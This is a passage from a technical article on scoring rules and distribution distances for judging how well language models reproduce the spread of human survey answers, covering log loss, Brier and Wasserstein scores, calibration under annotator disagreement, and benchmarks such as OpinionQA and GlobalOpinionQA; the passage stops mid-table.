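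A researcher who only wants to rank models doesn't need the floor. With many questions, one randomly chosen respondent per question is enough, because the average loss over single answers is the same as the average over the whole population.

### Which errors cost most

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose one model answers the worked question with (0.55, 0, 0.45), giving "neutral" no probability, and another answers with (0.20, 0.35, 0.45). The first model has the better Brier score, 0.695 against 0.730, but its log loss is infinite, while the second model's is 1.214.

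Log loss has no upper limit, so it depends most on how little probability a model gives to answers that people do choose. A nearly collapsed model with the distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a log loss of 2.54. Cutting the two small probabilities to 0.001 raises it to 3.80, and each further tenfold cut adds about 1.27. The Brier score can't exceed 2, and the first cut raises it only from 1.07 to 1.10.

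Log loss penalizes a given error more on a rarer answer, even when no probability is close to zero, because for small errors its excess is roughly half the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/pᵢ. Suppose a model estimated that 1% of Americans found affairs acceptable when the figure was 2%, and gave the extra point to "morally wrong". Its excess log loss would be about 15 times as large as if it had moved one point from "agree" to "disagree" in the worked question. Each error adds 0.0002 to the Brier score.

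Neyman recommends log loss to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. For surveys, log loss seems right if the researcher is studying small minorities, but it can also let a few careless respondents dominate the score. If 0.5% of people tick an absurd option by accident, a model that gave that option zero probability has an infinite loss.

**Locality.** Log loss doesn't depend on how a model divides its remaining probability among the answers that the respondent didn't choose. The distributions (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) and (0.45, 0.55, 0) both give "agree" a probability of 0.45, so if the respondent agrees, both have a log loss of 0.80. Their Brier scores are 0.465 and 0.605.

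Statisticians call a scoring rule *local* if it depends only on the probability the model gave the observed answer. With three or more possible answers, log loss is essentially the only strictly proper local rule. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) restates this earlier result.

The proof is short, at least for smooth rules. Let s(x) be the loss when the observed answer had probability x, and let s′(x) be its slope. If reporting the true shares minimizes the average loss, then moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another must leave that average unchanged to first order. So x·s′(x) must have the same value for any two shares that can occur together. With three answers, any two numbers between 0 and 1 can each occur with the same third share if it is small enough, so x·s′(x) is the same constant everywhere, and only a logarithm has that property.

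When there are only two answers, their probabilities add up to 1, and log loss is not the only strictly proper rule that is local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the observed answer. The Brier score is also local in this case, because it equals 2(1 − x)², where x is that probability. *Proper Scoring and Sufficiency* (Harremoës, 2015) accordingly requires at least three possible outcomes for a related uniqueness theorem.

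The statistician José Bernardo held that a score should be local, meaning that it should depend only on the probability given to the true value. Gneiting and Raftery quote him and reply that this "seems subject to debate", since atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that also give credit for probability placed near the true value.

For ordered answers, the *ranked probability score* gives credit for probability placed near the observed answer. It cuts the scale between each pair of neighbouring answers, measures how much probability the model puts below each cut, and adds up the squared errors. The worked question has two cuts, with a share of 0.35 below the cut between "disagree" and "neutral" and 0.55 below the cut between "neutral" and "agree".

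The proof for the Brier score applies to each cut separately, so the matching model again scores better than any other, at 0.475. The near-miss model scores 0.485, the uniform model 0.489 and the one-answer model 0.90. A model that always said "neutral" would score 0.80, better than the one-answer model, because no answer is more than one step from neutral. Under the Brier score, always saying "neutral" is the worst of the three one-answer strategies, at 1.60.

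This rule works only when the answers have an order. The answers on an agreement scale do, but Pew's third option, "not a moral issue", doesn't obviously lie between "morally acceptable" and "morally wrong".

### Spread earns nothing by itself

Strictly proper rules reward a model for matching the population's distribution, although people sometimes take them to favour varied answers. The uniform model has the most varied answers possible, yet it scores worse than the matching model under every rule above. If the whole population agreed, the one-answer model would have a loss of 0 under both log loss and the Brier score. The distribution (0.45, 0.20, 0.35), which was right for the divided public, would then score 0.80 nats and 0.465.

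Suppose we repair the one-answer model by moving probability from "agree" to the other two answers in equal shares. Its Brier score falls from 1.10 to 0.646 at (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), then rises if we flatten the distribution further. Spreading the probability removes most of the error, but an equal split can't reflect that "disagree" is more common than "neutral".

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap of this sort in real models. They asked four small language models to label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments and drew repeated samples at several *temperatures* (a higher temperature makes a model's answers more varied). They compared the models' labels with the human ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. Going from the lowest temperature to the highest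 reduced the divergence for every model, but only from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.547 to 0.454 for Qwen3-8B, the model that improved most. A much older kind of model trained on the human labels scored 0.299.

The models' answers also varied only slightly more on comments that divided the human annotators, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.24. When Inoshita and colleagues tuned the temperature to fit the human labels, the gap shrank by 1% to 4%. Correcting how often each emotion appeared shrank the gap by 12% to 14% for three of the models but widened it for Qwen3-8B. Some of the remaining gap is probably sampling noise, since only three to five people labelled each comment, choosing from 28 categories.

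### Calibration against majority labels

Kohli's model had a higher expected calibration error after training on the full human shares. This measure penalizes a model that states the true shares when "right" means matching the majority label, even though such a model seems well calibrated by definition. The matching model's top answer, "agree", is then always right, but its confidence is only 0.45, so its error is 0.55. The one-answer model gives "agree" a probability of 1, so its error is 0.

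Baan, Aziz and colleagues identified this problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). They used items from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its creators had picked items that an earlier panel of five found hard to agree on. An "oracle" that reported the exact share of people who chose each answer had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary trained model, had an error of 0.14 and so looked better calibrated than the oracle.

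Baan and colleagues then adjusted RoBERTa with temperature scaling. The model's calibration error dropped from 0.14 to 0.03, almost perfect by the usual standard. Its average distance from the human shares barely moved, from 0.26 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend measuring that distance item by item. (They use the total variation distance and call it a proper scoring rule. It is lowest at the true shares when we compare whole distributions, but it isn't proper when we score one respondent at a time.)

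Tuning a model on majority labels can worsen its calibration against the labels annotators actually gave. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, simulated a task with three groups of items, two clear-cut and one on which annotators split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling on the majority labels cut the calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against labels drawn from the annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Every item in the divided group had the same majority label, so the tuning raised the model's confidence on those items when it should have reflected the annotators' disagreement.

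Minimizing a strictly proper rule recovers whichever distribution the labels come from, which may not be the distribution of human answers. Suppose a question splits the population 70 to 30 and each label is the majority vote of a randomly chosen panel. The label will be the more popular answer 78% of the time with panels of three and 84% of the time with panels of five, so a model that minimizes log loss on these labels will give that answer a probability of 0.78 or 0.84 instead of 0.70. Temperature scaling can have the same problem when it is fitted to majority labels, because it picks its temperature by minimizing log loss.

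The remedy can be as simple as keeping one person's answer per item. Tao and colleagues tuned models on a single annotation per item and matched the results of tuning on the full split of annotators' answers on all four of their benchmarks, although two of those used simulated annotators. If people split 70/30 on an item, one randomly chosen person gives the minority answer 30% of the time, so single labels match the split on average, whereas a large panel's majority vote almost never goes to the minority.

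Checking a model on individual items takes more data, because each item needs many answers. In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme collected two or three ratings per item on a continuous scale instead of 100 labels. The ratings put five models in the same order as the full set of labels did. But different distributions can have the same average. If "agree" counts as 1, "neutral" as 0.5 and "disagree" as 0, the population's average is 0.55. A model with the distribution (0.55, 0, 0.45) has the same average, even though it gives "neutral" no probability.

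Item-by-item comparison matters because a model can be calibrated overall without distinguishing one question from another. Suppose 90% of people say yes to one question and 10% say yes to another. A model that predicts 50% yes both times is calibrated across the pair, since half of all the answers are yes. But its Brier score is 0.50 on each question, while a model that predicted the true shares would score 0.18. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how meteorologists separate calibration from discrimination by splitting the average score into miscalibration, the ability to discriminate between cases, and overall uncertainty.

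*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that Baan and colleagues treat the share of annotators who chose each answer as its right probability by definition. If a question has a correct answer and people's mistakes are independent noise, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows. A 70% share would then greatly understate the chance that the majority is correct.

That is a good objection for factual questions, and a later paper by Baan and colleagues accepts the distinction. A question-answering system needs an estimate of its chance of being right so that it can decline questions it is likely to get wrong. But the objection does not apply when the model's task is to describe how a public divides, because 70% is then the correct figure.

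### Taking decisions from the shares

A user who wants a single answer loses nothing when a model reports the true shares. The user can take the mode, "agree", which gets a majority accuracy of 1 and the highest possible match rate, 0.45. The user can instead take the median, "neutral", which is also the best answer when confusing "agree" with "disagree" counts double.

This holds for every decision that depends on how people answer. Parry and colleagues point out that the repair that turned the match rate into the zero-one score turns any table of losses into a proper rule. Because the rule is proper, no report leads to better decisions on average than the true shares.

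Reporting the human shares is therefore ideal under both majority accuracy and strictly proper rules. The two conflict when the model outputs a single answer, because one answer can't convey the shares, and an answer sampled from them will often be a minority one. They can also rank imperfect models differently, as with the near-miss and one-answer models.

A model that is close to the population can still pick the wrong answer as the mode, but that answer's population share can't be far below the true mode's. If the model ranks an answer above the true mode, the gap between the two answers' population shares is at most the sum of the model's errors on them. The near-miss model's errors add up to 14 points, and its choice, "disagree", is 10 points below the mode. In general the gap is at most √(2D), where D is the model's excess Brier score, so a model with an excess of 0.0002 picks an answer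 at most two points below the mode. Such a model gets the mode wrong only when the top answers are nearly tied, but majority accuracy counts each of these cases as a complete failure.

The near-miss model also does better on other decisions. When confusing "agree" with "disagree" carries twice the penalty of other errors, a user who trusts its distribution will answer "neutral", which is the best choice. A user who trusts the one-answer model will answer "agree", which has a larger average penalty.

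Gneiting and Raftery present a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that connects scoring rules for questions with two answers to decisions like these. Suppose many moderators use a model's probabilities to decide whether to remove comments. Each has a threshold t and removes a comment if the model's probability of "toxic" is above it. Wrongly removing a comment gives that moderator a loss of t, and missing a toxic one gives a loss of 1 − t. The moderator who thought a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 20%.

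If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the moderators' average cost is exactly a quarter of the Brier score. Weighting each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)) gives log loss instead, and makes a moderator with a threshold of 1% count about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 50%. A developer who knows the users' thresholds can choose weights to suit them, and the rule remains strictly proper as long as every range of thresholds has some weight.

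## Distances between whole distributions, and how they fail on one respondent at a time

Log loss and the Brier score compare a model with one answer at a time. Researchers who compare language models with surveys usually measure how far the model's distribution q is from the population shares p, most often with one of three distances.

### Three distances

The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions,

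TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Total variation distance is the smallest amount of probability we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The near-miss model puts seven percentage points too little on "agree" and seven too much on "disagree", so its distance is 0.07.

Total variation treats all wrong answers alike. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, give an example of how this can mislead. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" and a model that always says "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1, even though "a fair amount" is much closer to what people said.

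They used the *Wasserstein distance* instead, which multiplies the probability moved by the number of steps it has to travel. For answers in order, one step apart, it uses the same cuts as the ranked probability score but doesn't square the differences:

W(p, q) = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|,

where Pₖ is the share of people below cut k and Qₖ is the model's probability below it. In the worked question, 0.35 and 0.55 of the population are below the two cuts, against 0.42 and 0.62 for the near-miss model. Its distance is therefore 0.14, which is seven points of probability moved two steps.

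The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 to 1. It stays finite even if the model gives no probability to an answer that people choose, because m is never zero there. Many papers report its square root, the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. The paper that introduced ChaosNLI, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020), preferred this version to the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it is symmetric and bounded.

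| | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-miss model | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.004 |
| Uniform model | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.019 |
| One-answer model | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.352 |

Each distance is zero only when q equals p. This is obvious from the formula for total variation. A Wasserstein distance of zero means the shares below every cut agree, which fixes the share of every answer. A Jensen–Shannon divergence of zero means both distributions equal their average. So if the reference is the full population, calibrated spread is the only way to minimize any of the three distances.

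### Different rankings

Total variation and Jensen–Shannon rank the near-miss model above the uniform model, but Wasserstein ranks it very slightly below, because Wasserstein also counts how far the misplaced probability is from where it should be. The uniform model misplaces more probability, but all of it is on "neutral", one step away. The near-miss model's misplaced probability is at the opposite end of the scale from where it should be. Like the strictly proper rules, these distances all rank the same model first but order the others differently.

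The Wasserstein ranking also depends on the order of the answers. Listing them alphabetically, as "agree", "disagree" and "neutral", and numbering them 1 to 3 would lower the near-miss model's distance to 0.07 and raise the uniform model's to 0.25. An agreement scale has a natural order, but the answers to many survey questions do not. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, judge that only about 40% of the answer sets in OpinionQA, the dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built, are properly ordered. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) switched to the Jensen–Shannon distance for a dataset of international surveys because its answers generally had no order.

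Some researchers report more than one distance, as *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) does by using total variation and Wasserstein as complementary measures. That seems wise, though a model could match the human answers well on every question separately and still get the relationships between answers to different questions wrong. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 survey participants in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings and the prompt. He checked whether each simulation ranked the participants correctly, reproduced the spread of their scores and recovered the correlation between two scales. Set-ups that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another.

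### One respondent at a time

Sometimes a researcher has only one person's answer to each question, or a developer trains a model on individual answers. They can treat each answer as a distribution, with 1 at the chosen option and 0 elsewhere, and average the model's distance from it over many respondents. This changes which prediction scores best under all three distances.

**Total variation.** If a respondent gives answer j, the model's probability for that answer is too low by 1 − qⱼ, and its probabilities for the other answers are too high by the same total. The distance is therefore 1 − qⱼ, and the average over the population is

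1 − Σ pⱼqⱼ,

which is one minus the match rate. Minimizing it means putting all the probability on the most common answer. The one-answer model, which was the worst of the four against the full population, now has the lowest distance, 0.55, and the matching model has 0.635.

The **Wasserstein distance** to one respondent's answer is the average number of steps between that answer and the model's, weighted by the model's probabilities. Averaged over respondents, the distance is 1.10 steps from "disagree", 0.80 from "neutral" and 0.90 from "agree". The expected score is again linear in q, so a model minimizes it by putting all its probability on the answer with the smallest average distance. That answer is "neutral", the median, for the same reason that the median minimized absolute error in Gneiting's simulation. Always answering "neutral" scores 0.80, while the matching model scores 0.95,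 which is worse than even the uniform model's 0.933.

**Jensen–Shannon.** Let x be the probability the model gave to the respondent's answer. The average distribution m then has (1 + x)/2 at that answer and half of the model's probability everywhere else. Substituting this into the definition gives

JS = 1 + ½[x log₂ x − (1 + x) log₂(1 + x)].

Like log loss, the score depends only on x, but its slope is −½ log₂(1 + 1/x). At the best response, moving a little probability between two answers must not change the expected score, so pᵢ log(1 + 1/qᵢ) has to be equal for all the answers. Log loss instead requires pᵢ/qᵢ to be equal, so its best response matches the shares.

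Suppose people split 70 to 30. If the model reports 70/30, the two sides of the condition (in natural logarithms) are 0.62 and 0.44, so the model improves its score by moving probability to the more common answer. The two sides are equal, at 0.56, when the model reports about 82/18. The curve is convex, so this is the only minimum. In the worked question, the best report is about (0.54, 0.11, 0.35), which gives "neutral" roughly half its true share.

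Under Jensen–Shannon, the best response exaggerates the majority because the penalty for giving a rare answer too little probability is smaller than under log loss. As the probability x given to the respondent's answer shrinks, the slope of log loss grows like 1/x, but the slope of Jensen–Shannon grows only like the logarithm of 1/x. That slope still grows without limit, so the best response never gives zero probability to an answer that some people choose.

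| Average distance to one respondent | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-answer model | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.550 |
| Always "neutral" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| Matching model | 0.635 | 0.95 | 0.435 |
| Near-miss model | 0.642 | 0.964 | 0.441 |
| Uniform model | 0.667 | 0.933 | 0.459 |

The matching model has the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence in the table, and the best response improves on it only slightly, at 0.429. Taking the square root, which gives the Jensen–Shannon distance, makes the matching model do much worse. With a 70/30 split, the average distance to one respondent is about 0.50 for a model that reports the true shares and 0.30, the lowest possible, for one that always gives the majority answer. The square root doesn't change which model is closest to a population on a single question, but here we take it for each respondent before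 averaging, which rewards a model for matching some respondents exactly.

The *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, has a similar problem. If we average the squared distance over single respondents, a model scores best by making each answer's probability proportional to the square of that answer's share, so a 70/30 split becomes about 84/16. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which used Hellinger alongside Jensen–Shannon to compare models with public opinion in Asia, avoided this by combining the respondents into weighted shares before calculating any distance.

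Some researchers want a loss that neglects minority labels. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained image classifiers on data in which some labels were wrong. They show that a weighted form of Jensen–Shannon lies between log loss and mean absolute error, and that an adjustable parameter sets its position between them. Against a single label, the sum of absolute errors is twice the total variation distance, so changing this parameter moves the best response between the true shares and the mode. Neglecting minority labels is useful if they are mistakes, but not if they are sincere answers.

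### Squared distances and small panels

Distances between whole distributions fail when computed one respondent at a time, because a model's average distance from individual respondents differs from its distance from the population's distribution. The Brier score and the ranked probability score avoid this problem because they use squared distances. The average squared distance from respondents equals the squared distance from the population plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

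Developers usually train a model by calculating a loss on a small sample and adjusting the model to reduce it. This works if the average adjustment over many samples points in the same direction as the adjustment for the full population. In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence has this property and the Wasserstein distance does not.

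"The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients" recommends the *Cramér distance*, which sums the squared differences between the cumulative shares at each cut, Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ)². This is the part of the ranked probability score that the model can affect, so it takes account of the order of the answers, and a model still scores best by reporting the true shares. Among distances that raise the differences at the cuts to a power of one or more, only the squared one has unbiased gradients when they are estimated from samples.

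Larger samples reduce the Wasserstein problem but don't remove it. Bellemare and colleagues prove that for any sample size, there is some divided population for which the best response is to give a single answer. With two possible answers, total variation and Wasserstein distance are the same, and the best response is the median of the shares that panels of that size produce. If 20% of people hold the minority view, 51% of panels of three contain nobody who holds it, so the median is zero and the model scores best by never giving that answer. With panels of ten, the same happens to any answer with a share below 6.7%, and with panels of 100, below 0.7%.

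The error can also rise and fall as the panel grows. For a 70/30 split, the best response is 67/33 with three respondents, 80/20 with five and exactly 70/30 with ten. It is 80/20 with five because just over half of such panels contain at most one person in the minority.

Bellemare and colleagues also tested the distances by training networks to predict the year a song was written from 90 numerical features. Each song has only one year, so this resembles having one respondent per question. The network trained with the Wasserstein distance did significantly worse than the others. The one trained with the Cramér distance had the lowest error, even as measured by the Wasserstein distance. A developer can reasonably train with the Cramér distance and still report the Wasserstein distance from the population, if that is easier to interpret.

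### What a perfect model would score

A survey is also a finite sample, so its shares differ from the population's by chance. A perfect model will therefore have a distance above zero. In the worked question, its average total variation distance from the sample would be:

| Respondents | Matching model | One-answer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
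| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.55 |

Sampling noise increases the matching model's average distance from the human answers, but not the one-answer model's. If a sample has too many people who agree, the one-answer model's distance falls by as much as it would rise if the sample had too few by the same number. The matching model's distance increases in both cases.

This noise is hard to subtract because the amount that a small panel adds to the total variation or Wasserstein distance, unlike the Brier score, depends on how good the model is. Subtracting 0.055 from both models' scores at 100 respondents would be right for the matching model but too much for the one-answer model.

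The noise falls with the square root of the sample size. Getting it down to 0.01 in the worked question takes about 3,000 respondents, somewhat fewer than Pew had for its survey on morality. The subgroups in a survey are much smaller. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared models with 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education, and left out groups with fewer than 10 respondents. They measured uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, redrawing the respondents at random many times and recalculating the distance each time. The distance was on a scale from 0 to 1, and its 95% intervals were about 0.30 wide for groups of about 10 people and under 0.05 for groups of more than 300.

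To find the groups that each model represented worst, Czolgowski and Iyasele ranked groups by the lower end of the bootstrap interval, so that a tiny group couldn't reach the top through one unlucky sample. This is sensible, but it doesn't correct for the way noise inflates a good model's distance, because the redrawn samples are noisier than the original.

### Human baselines

Putting people in the model's place is a more direct way to find out what a perfect model would score. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) redrew respondents from the survey and measured the Wasserstein distance between the new sample and the original one. On OpinionQA the distance averaged 0.031, compared with 0.178 for a uniform model, which gives every option the same probability. Four language models, each tested with four kinds of prompt, scored between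 0.138 and 0.209, and six of the sixteen combinations did worse than the uniform model.

An error of 0.138 is about a quarter of the way from the score of an uninformed guess to a perfect score, though it might look small without these two reference points.

The human baseline also differs between groups. Suh and colleagues put it at 0.043 for people who didn't finish high school and 0.017 for people whose education ended with high school. One model's distances from these groups were 0.161 and 0.144, so the model seemed to represent the less educated group worse. Subtracting each group's baseline reverses the order, leaving 0.118 for the less educated group and 0.127 for the other. The subtraction is only approximate, for the reason above, but it shows that the raw ranking of the groups may come from their sample sizes.

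Researchers can also split the respondents into two halves and compare the halves. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) did this for average ratings in different societies and estimated that about a fifth of the apparent variation between societies was sampling noise. If a model predicted the true averages perfectly, its averages would vary less between societies than the survey's, and it could look as if it was flattening real cultural differences. The paper corrects for this by measuring only the variation that both halves share.

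A model can predict half of a human sample better than the other half does and still be imperfect. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its respondents randomly in half 1,000 times. For differences by ideology, the two halves correlated at only 0.35 across questions, while one fine-tuned model correlated at 0.47 with a half. The paper explains that the model's prediction has no sampling noise of its own. A noise-free prediction of the true values would have reached about 0.59, the square root of 0.35, so the model still fell short. When average answers were compared instead, the halves correlated at 0.98 and the model without fine-tuning reached 0.71, so noise explains very little of the model's shortfall there.

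The held-out group also needs to match the number of simulated respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 20% of its human sample against the other 80% and got about 0.83 on a combined measure of quality, where 1 is perfect. It describes this as the most that a perfect model could realistically achieve. But the held-out group had only 53 people, while each model produced 100 simulated respondents, so the human statistics were noisier. The ceiling for the models is probably somewhat higher.

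Comparing only average answers hides most of these problems, as well as the spread of the answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models approximated people's average answers about quantities well, but matched the whole distributions less closely than a simple baseline did.

### Significance tests and numbers of respondents

In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) object that the choice of distance is arbitrary and that there is no objective way to tell which values are large. They suggest testing whether the model's answers and the human answers could have come from the same distribution. Their *permutation test* pools the two sets of answers, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the difference between the groups. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone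 produces a difference at least as large as the observed one.

Hong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer 498 contentious questions from OpinionQA as a member of various demographic groups. For every group, the test rejected a match between the model's answers and people's answers on at least 75% of the questions. Rejections were more common on questions where people's answers varied more.

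A significance test can show whether a difference is real, but it can't replace a distance, because its result depends on the amount of data. Hong and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest difference at any cut. By their formula, the near-miss model's difference of 0.07 becomes significant at the usual 5% level with about 750 answers on each side. The same model would usually pass with 200 answers on each side and almost certainly fail with 10,000. No real model matches a population exactly, so with enough answers the test will reject every model.

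The number of people needed per question also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Kohli trained models on labels from between 3 and 100 annotators per item. About 10 annotators were enough to get 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human shares, but the models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagreed about. Kohli explains that a few annotators are enough to estimate the largest share, which dominates the divergence, but the full shape of the distribution depends on the smaller shares. The conclusions held when Kohli trained the models on 80 people's labels and scored them against the other 20 people's, to check that they weren't just fitting particular annotators.

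Comparing two models reliably can take more than the three to five raters per item that most datasets have. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found by simulation that the best balance between items and raters depends on the metric. Extra raters help most when an item's score uses the whole distribution of responses, and the paper suggests that as many as 100 per item could be worthwhile. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) notes that the same raters usually label many items, so their habits carry over from one item to the next. When its simulations included this, the best number of raters for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, rose from 40 to 100.

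### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

The Wasserstein distance became a common way to score models against public opinion through OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, along with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability of each option. They defined a model's *alignment* with a group as

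1 − W/(N − 1),

averaged over the questions, where N is the number of options. Dividing by N − 1, the longest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1. They left out "refused" because it has no place on a scale, and put a final option such as "neither" in the middle.

In the worked question, this score is 0.55 for the one-answer model, 0.93 for the near-miss model and 0.933 for the uniform model. High scores are easy to get, so Santurkar and colleagues compared the models with people. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

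Models that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback did worse than its untuned models. With political moderates, for example, the untuned davinci scored 0.792 and the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. The tuned models had also moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Telling a model which group to imitate usually helped, but only modestly.

Much of the drop seems to have come from opinion collapse. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 0.99 of its probability to one option. Santurkar and colleagues compared the models with a sharpened version of each group's distribution, concentrated on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Judged by its top answers, it would have looked highly representative of Democrats.

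A low alignment score can therefore mean that a model holds an unusual view or that it gives a common view too consistently. In the worked question, always answering "agree" lowers the score by 0.45 without changing the top answer. Santurkar and colleagues described their measure as a probe for understanding models and warned against treating it as a benchmark to optimize.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They scored similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This score would be 0.41 for the one-answer model, 0.86 for the uniform model and 0.93 for the near-miss model. The answers of the Anthropic model they tested were closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia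 and some European and South American countries.

They also found the model far too certain on some questions. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, though 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. When the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a country's position in the ranking may depend partly on how many of its people chose that answer.

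### Flat predictions and flat targets

A model with no information about a population can also score close to it. If a model gives every option the same probability, its distance from people's answers depends only on how evenly those answers are divided. On Pew's figures, leaving out people who gave no answer, this uniform model has a total variation distance of 0.19 from Americans' views on pornography and 0.58 from their views on extramarital affairs. It would appear to predict views on pornography three times as well, though it has no information about either topic. When groups are compared, the uniform model is always closest to the group whose answers are most evenly divided.

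Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that this explains many of the published findings. They gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the models favoured certain positions and labels, such as the option marked "A". To remove these biases, they shuffled the options and averaged each model's answers over the orders. The untuned models' answers then became almost uniform, whatever the question. Tuned models' answers varied more but were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

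The models seemed most aligned with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that untuned models were closest to moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, and that all the models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In the same surveys, the groups closest to the untuned models had the most uniform answers in their categories, while widowed and older people had the least uniform.

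This explanation is convincing for the untuned models, and it also weakens the comparison between tuned and untuned ones. A nearly uniform model scores well on a divisive question without any knowledge of how people answer, which may account for part of the gap between davinci and text-davinci-003. The explanation is less convincing for the largest tuned models. Three of them, all from the Llama family, did not follow the pattern until the researchers shuffled the options, and averaging over shuffled options can itself flatten a model's answers. For example, a model that always picks "A" looks certain in any one order, but averaging over the orders makes its answers look uniform.

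Comparing a model's distance from the human answers with the uniform distribution's, question by question, helps to separate knowledge from luck, and so does checking the model's top answers. Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several models trained on different communities' writing. It cut the share of OpinionQA questions with the wrong top answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, far worse than the uniform distribution's 0.178. It had learned more about which answers were popular, but it put too much probability on its top answers.

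## Which output is scored: chosen answers, token probabilities, samples or stated percentages

The scores so far take the model distribution, q, as given. Researchers can get q from a language model in several ways, which can give very different distributions for the same model. A score gives developers a reason to improve only the output used to compute it. A model can therefore score perfectly on the percentages it states and still give nearly every user the same answer.

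### Four outputs

When a language model answers a question, it calculates a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Software then picks one token, using a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the model normally gives the same answer every time. Many evaluations score this single answer.

Researchers can also read the *next-token probabilities* directly. They label the options A, B and C and record the probability the model gives to each letter, as Santurkar and colleagues did for OpinionQA.

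Researchers who can't see a model's token probabilities can draw *repeated samples*, asking the same question many times at a temperature above zero and counting the answers. Some describe a different person in each prompt to imitate a survey sample.

Researchers can also ask the model to write down what percentage of a group of people would choose each answer. Many papers call these *stated percentages* a "verbalized" distribution.

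Suppose one model gives these outputs for the worked question:

| Output | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Total variation | Brier score | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Many samples at temperature 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.05 | 1 |
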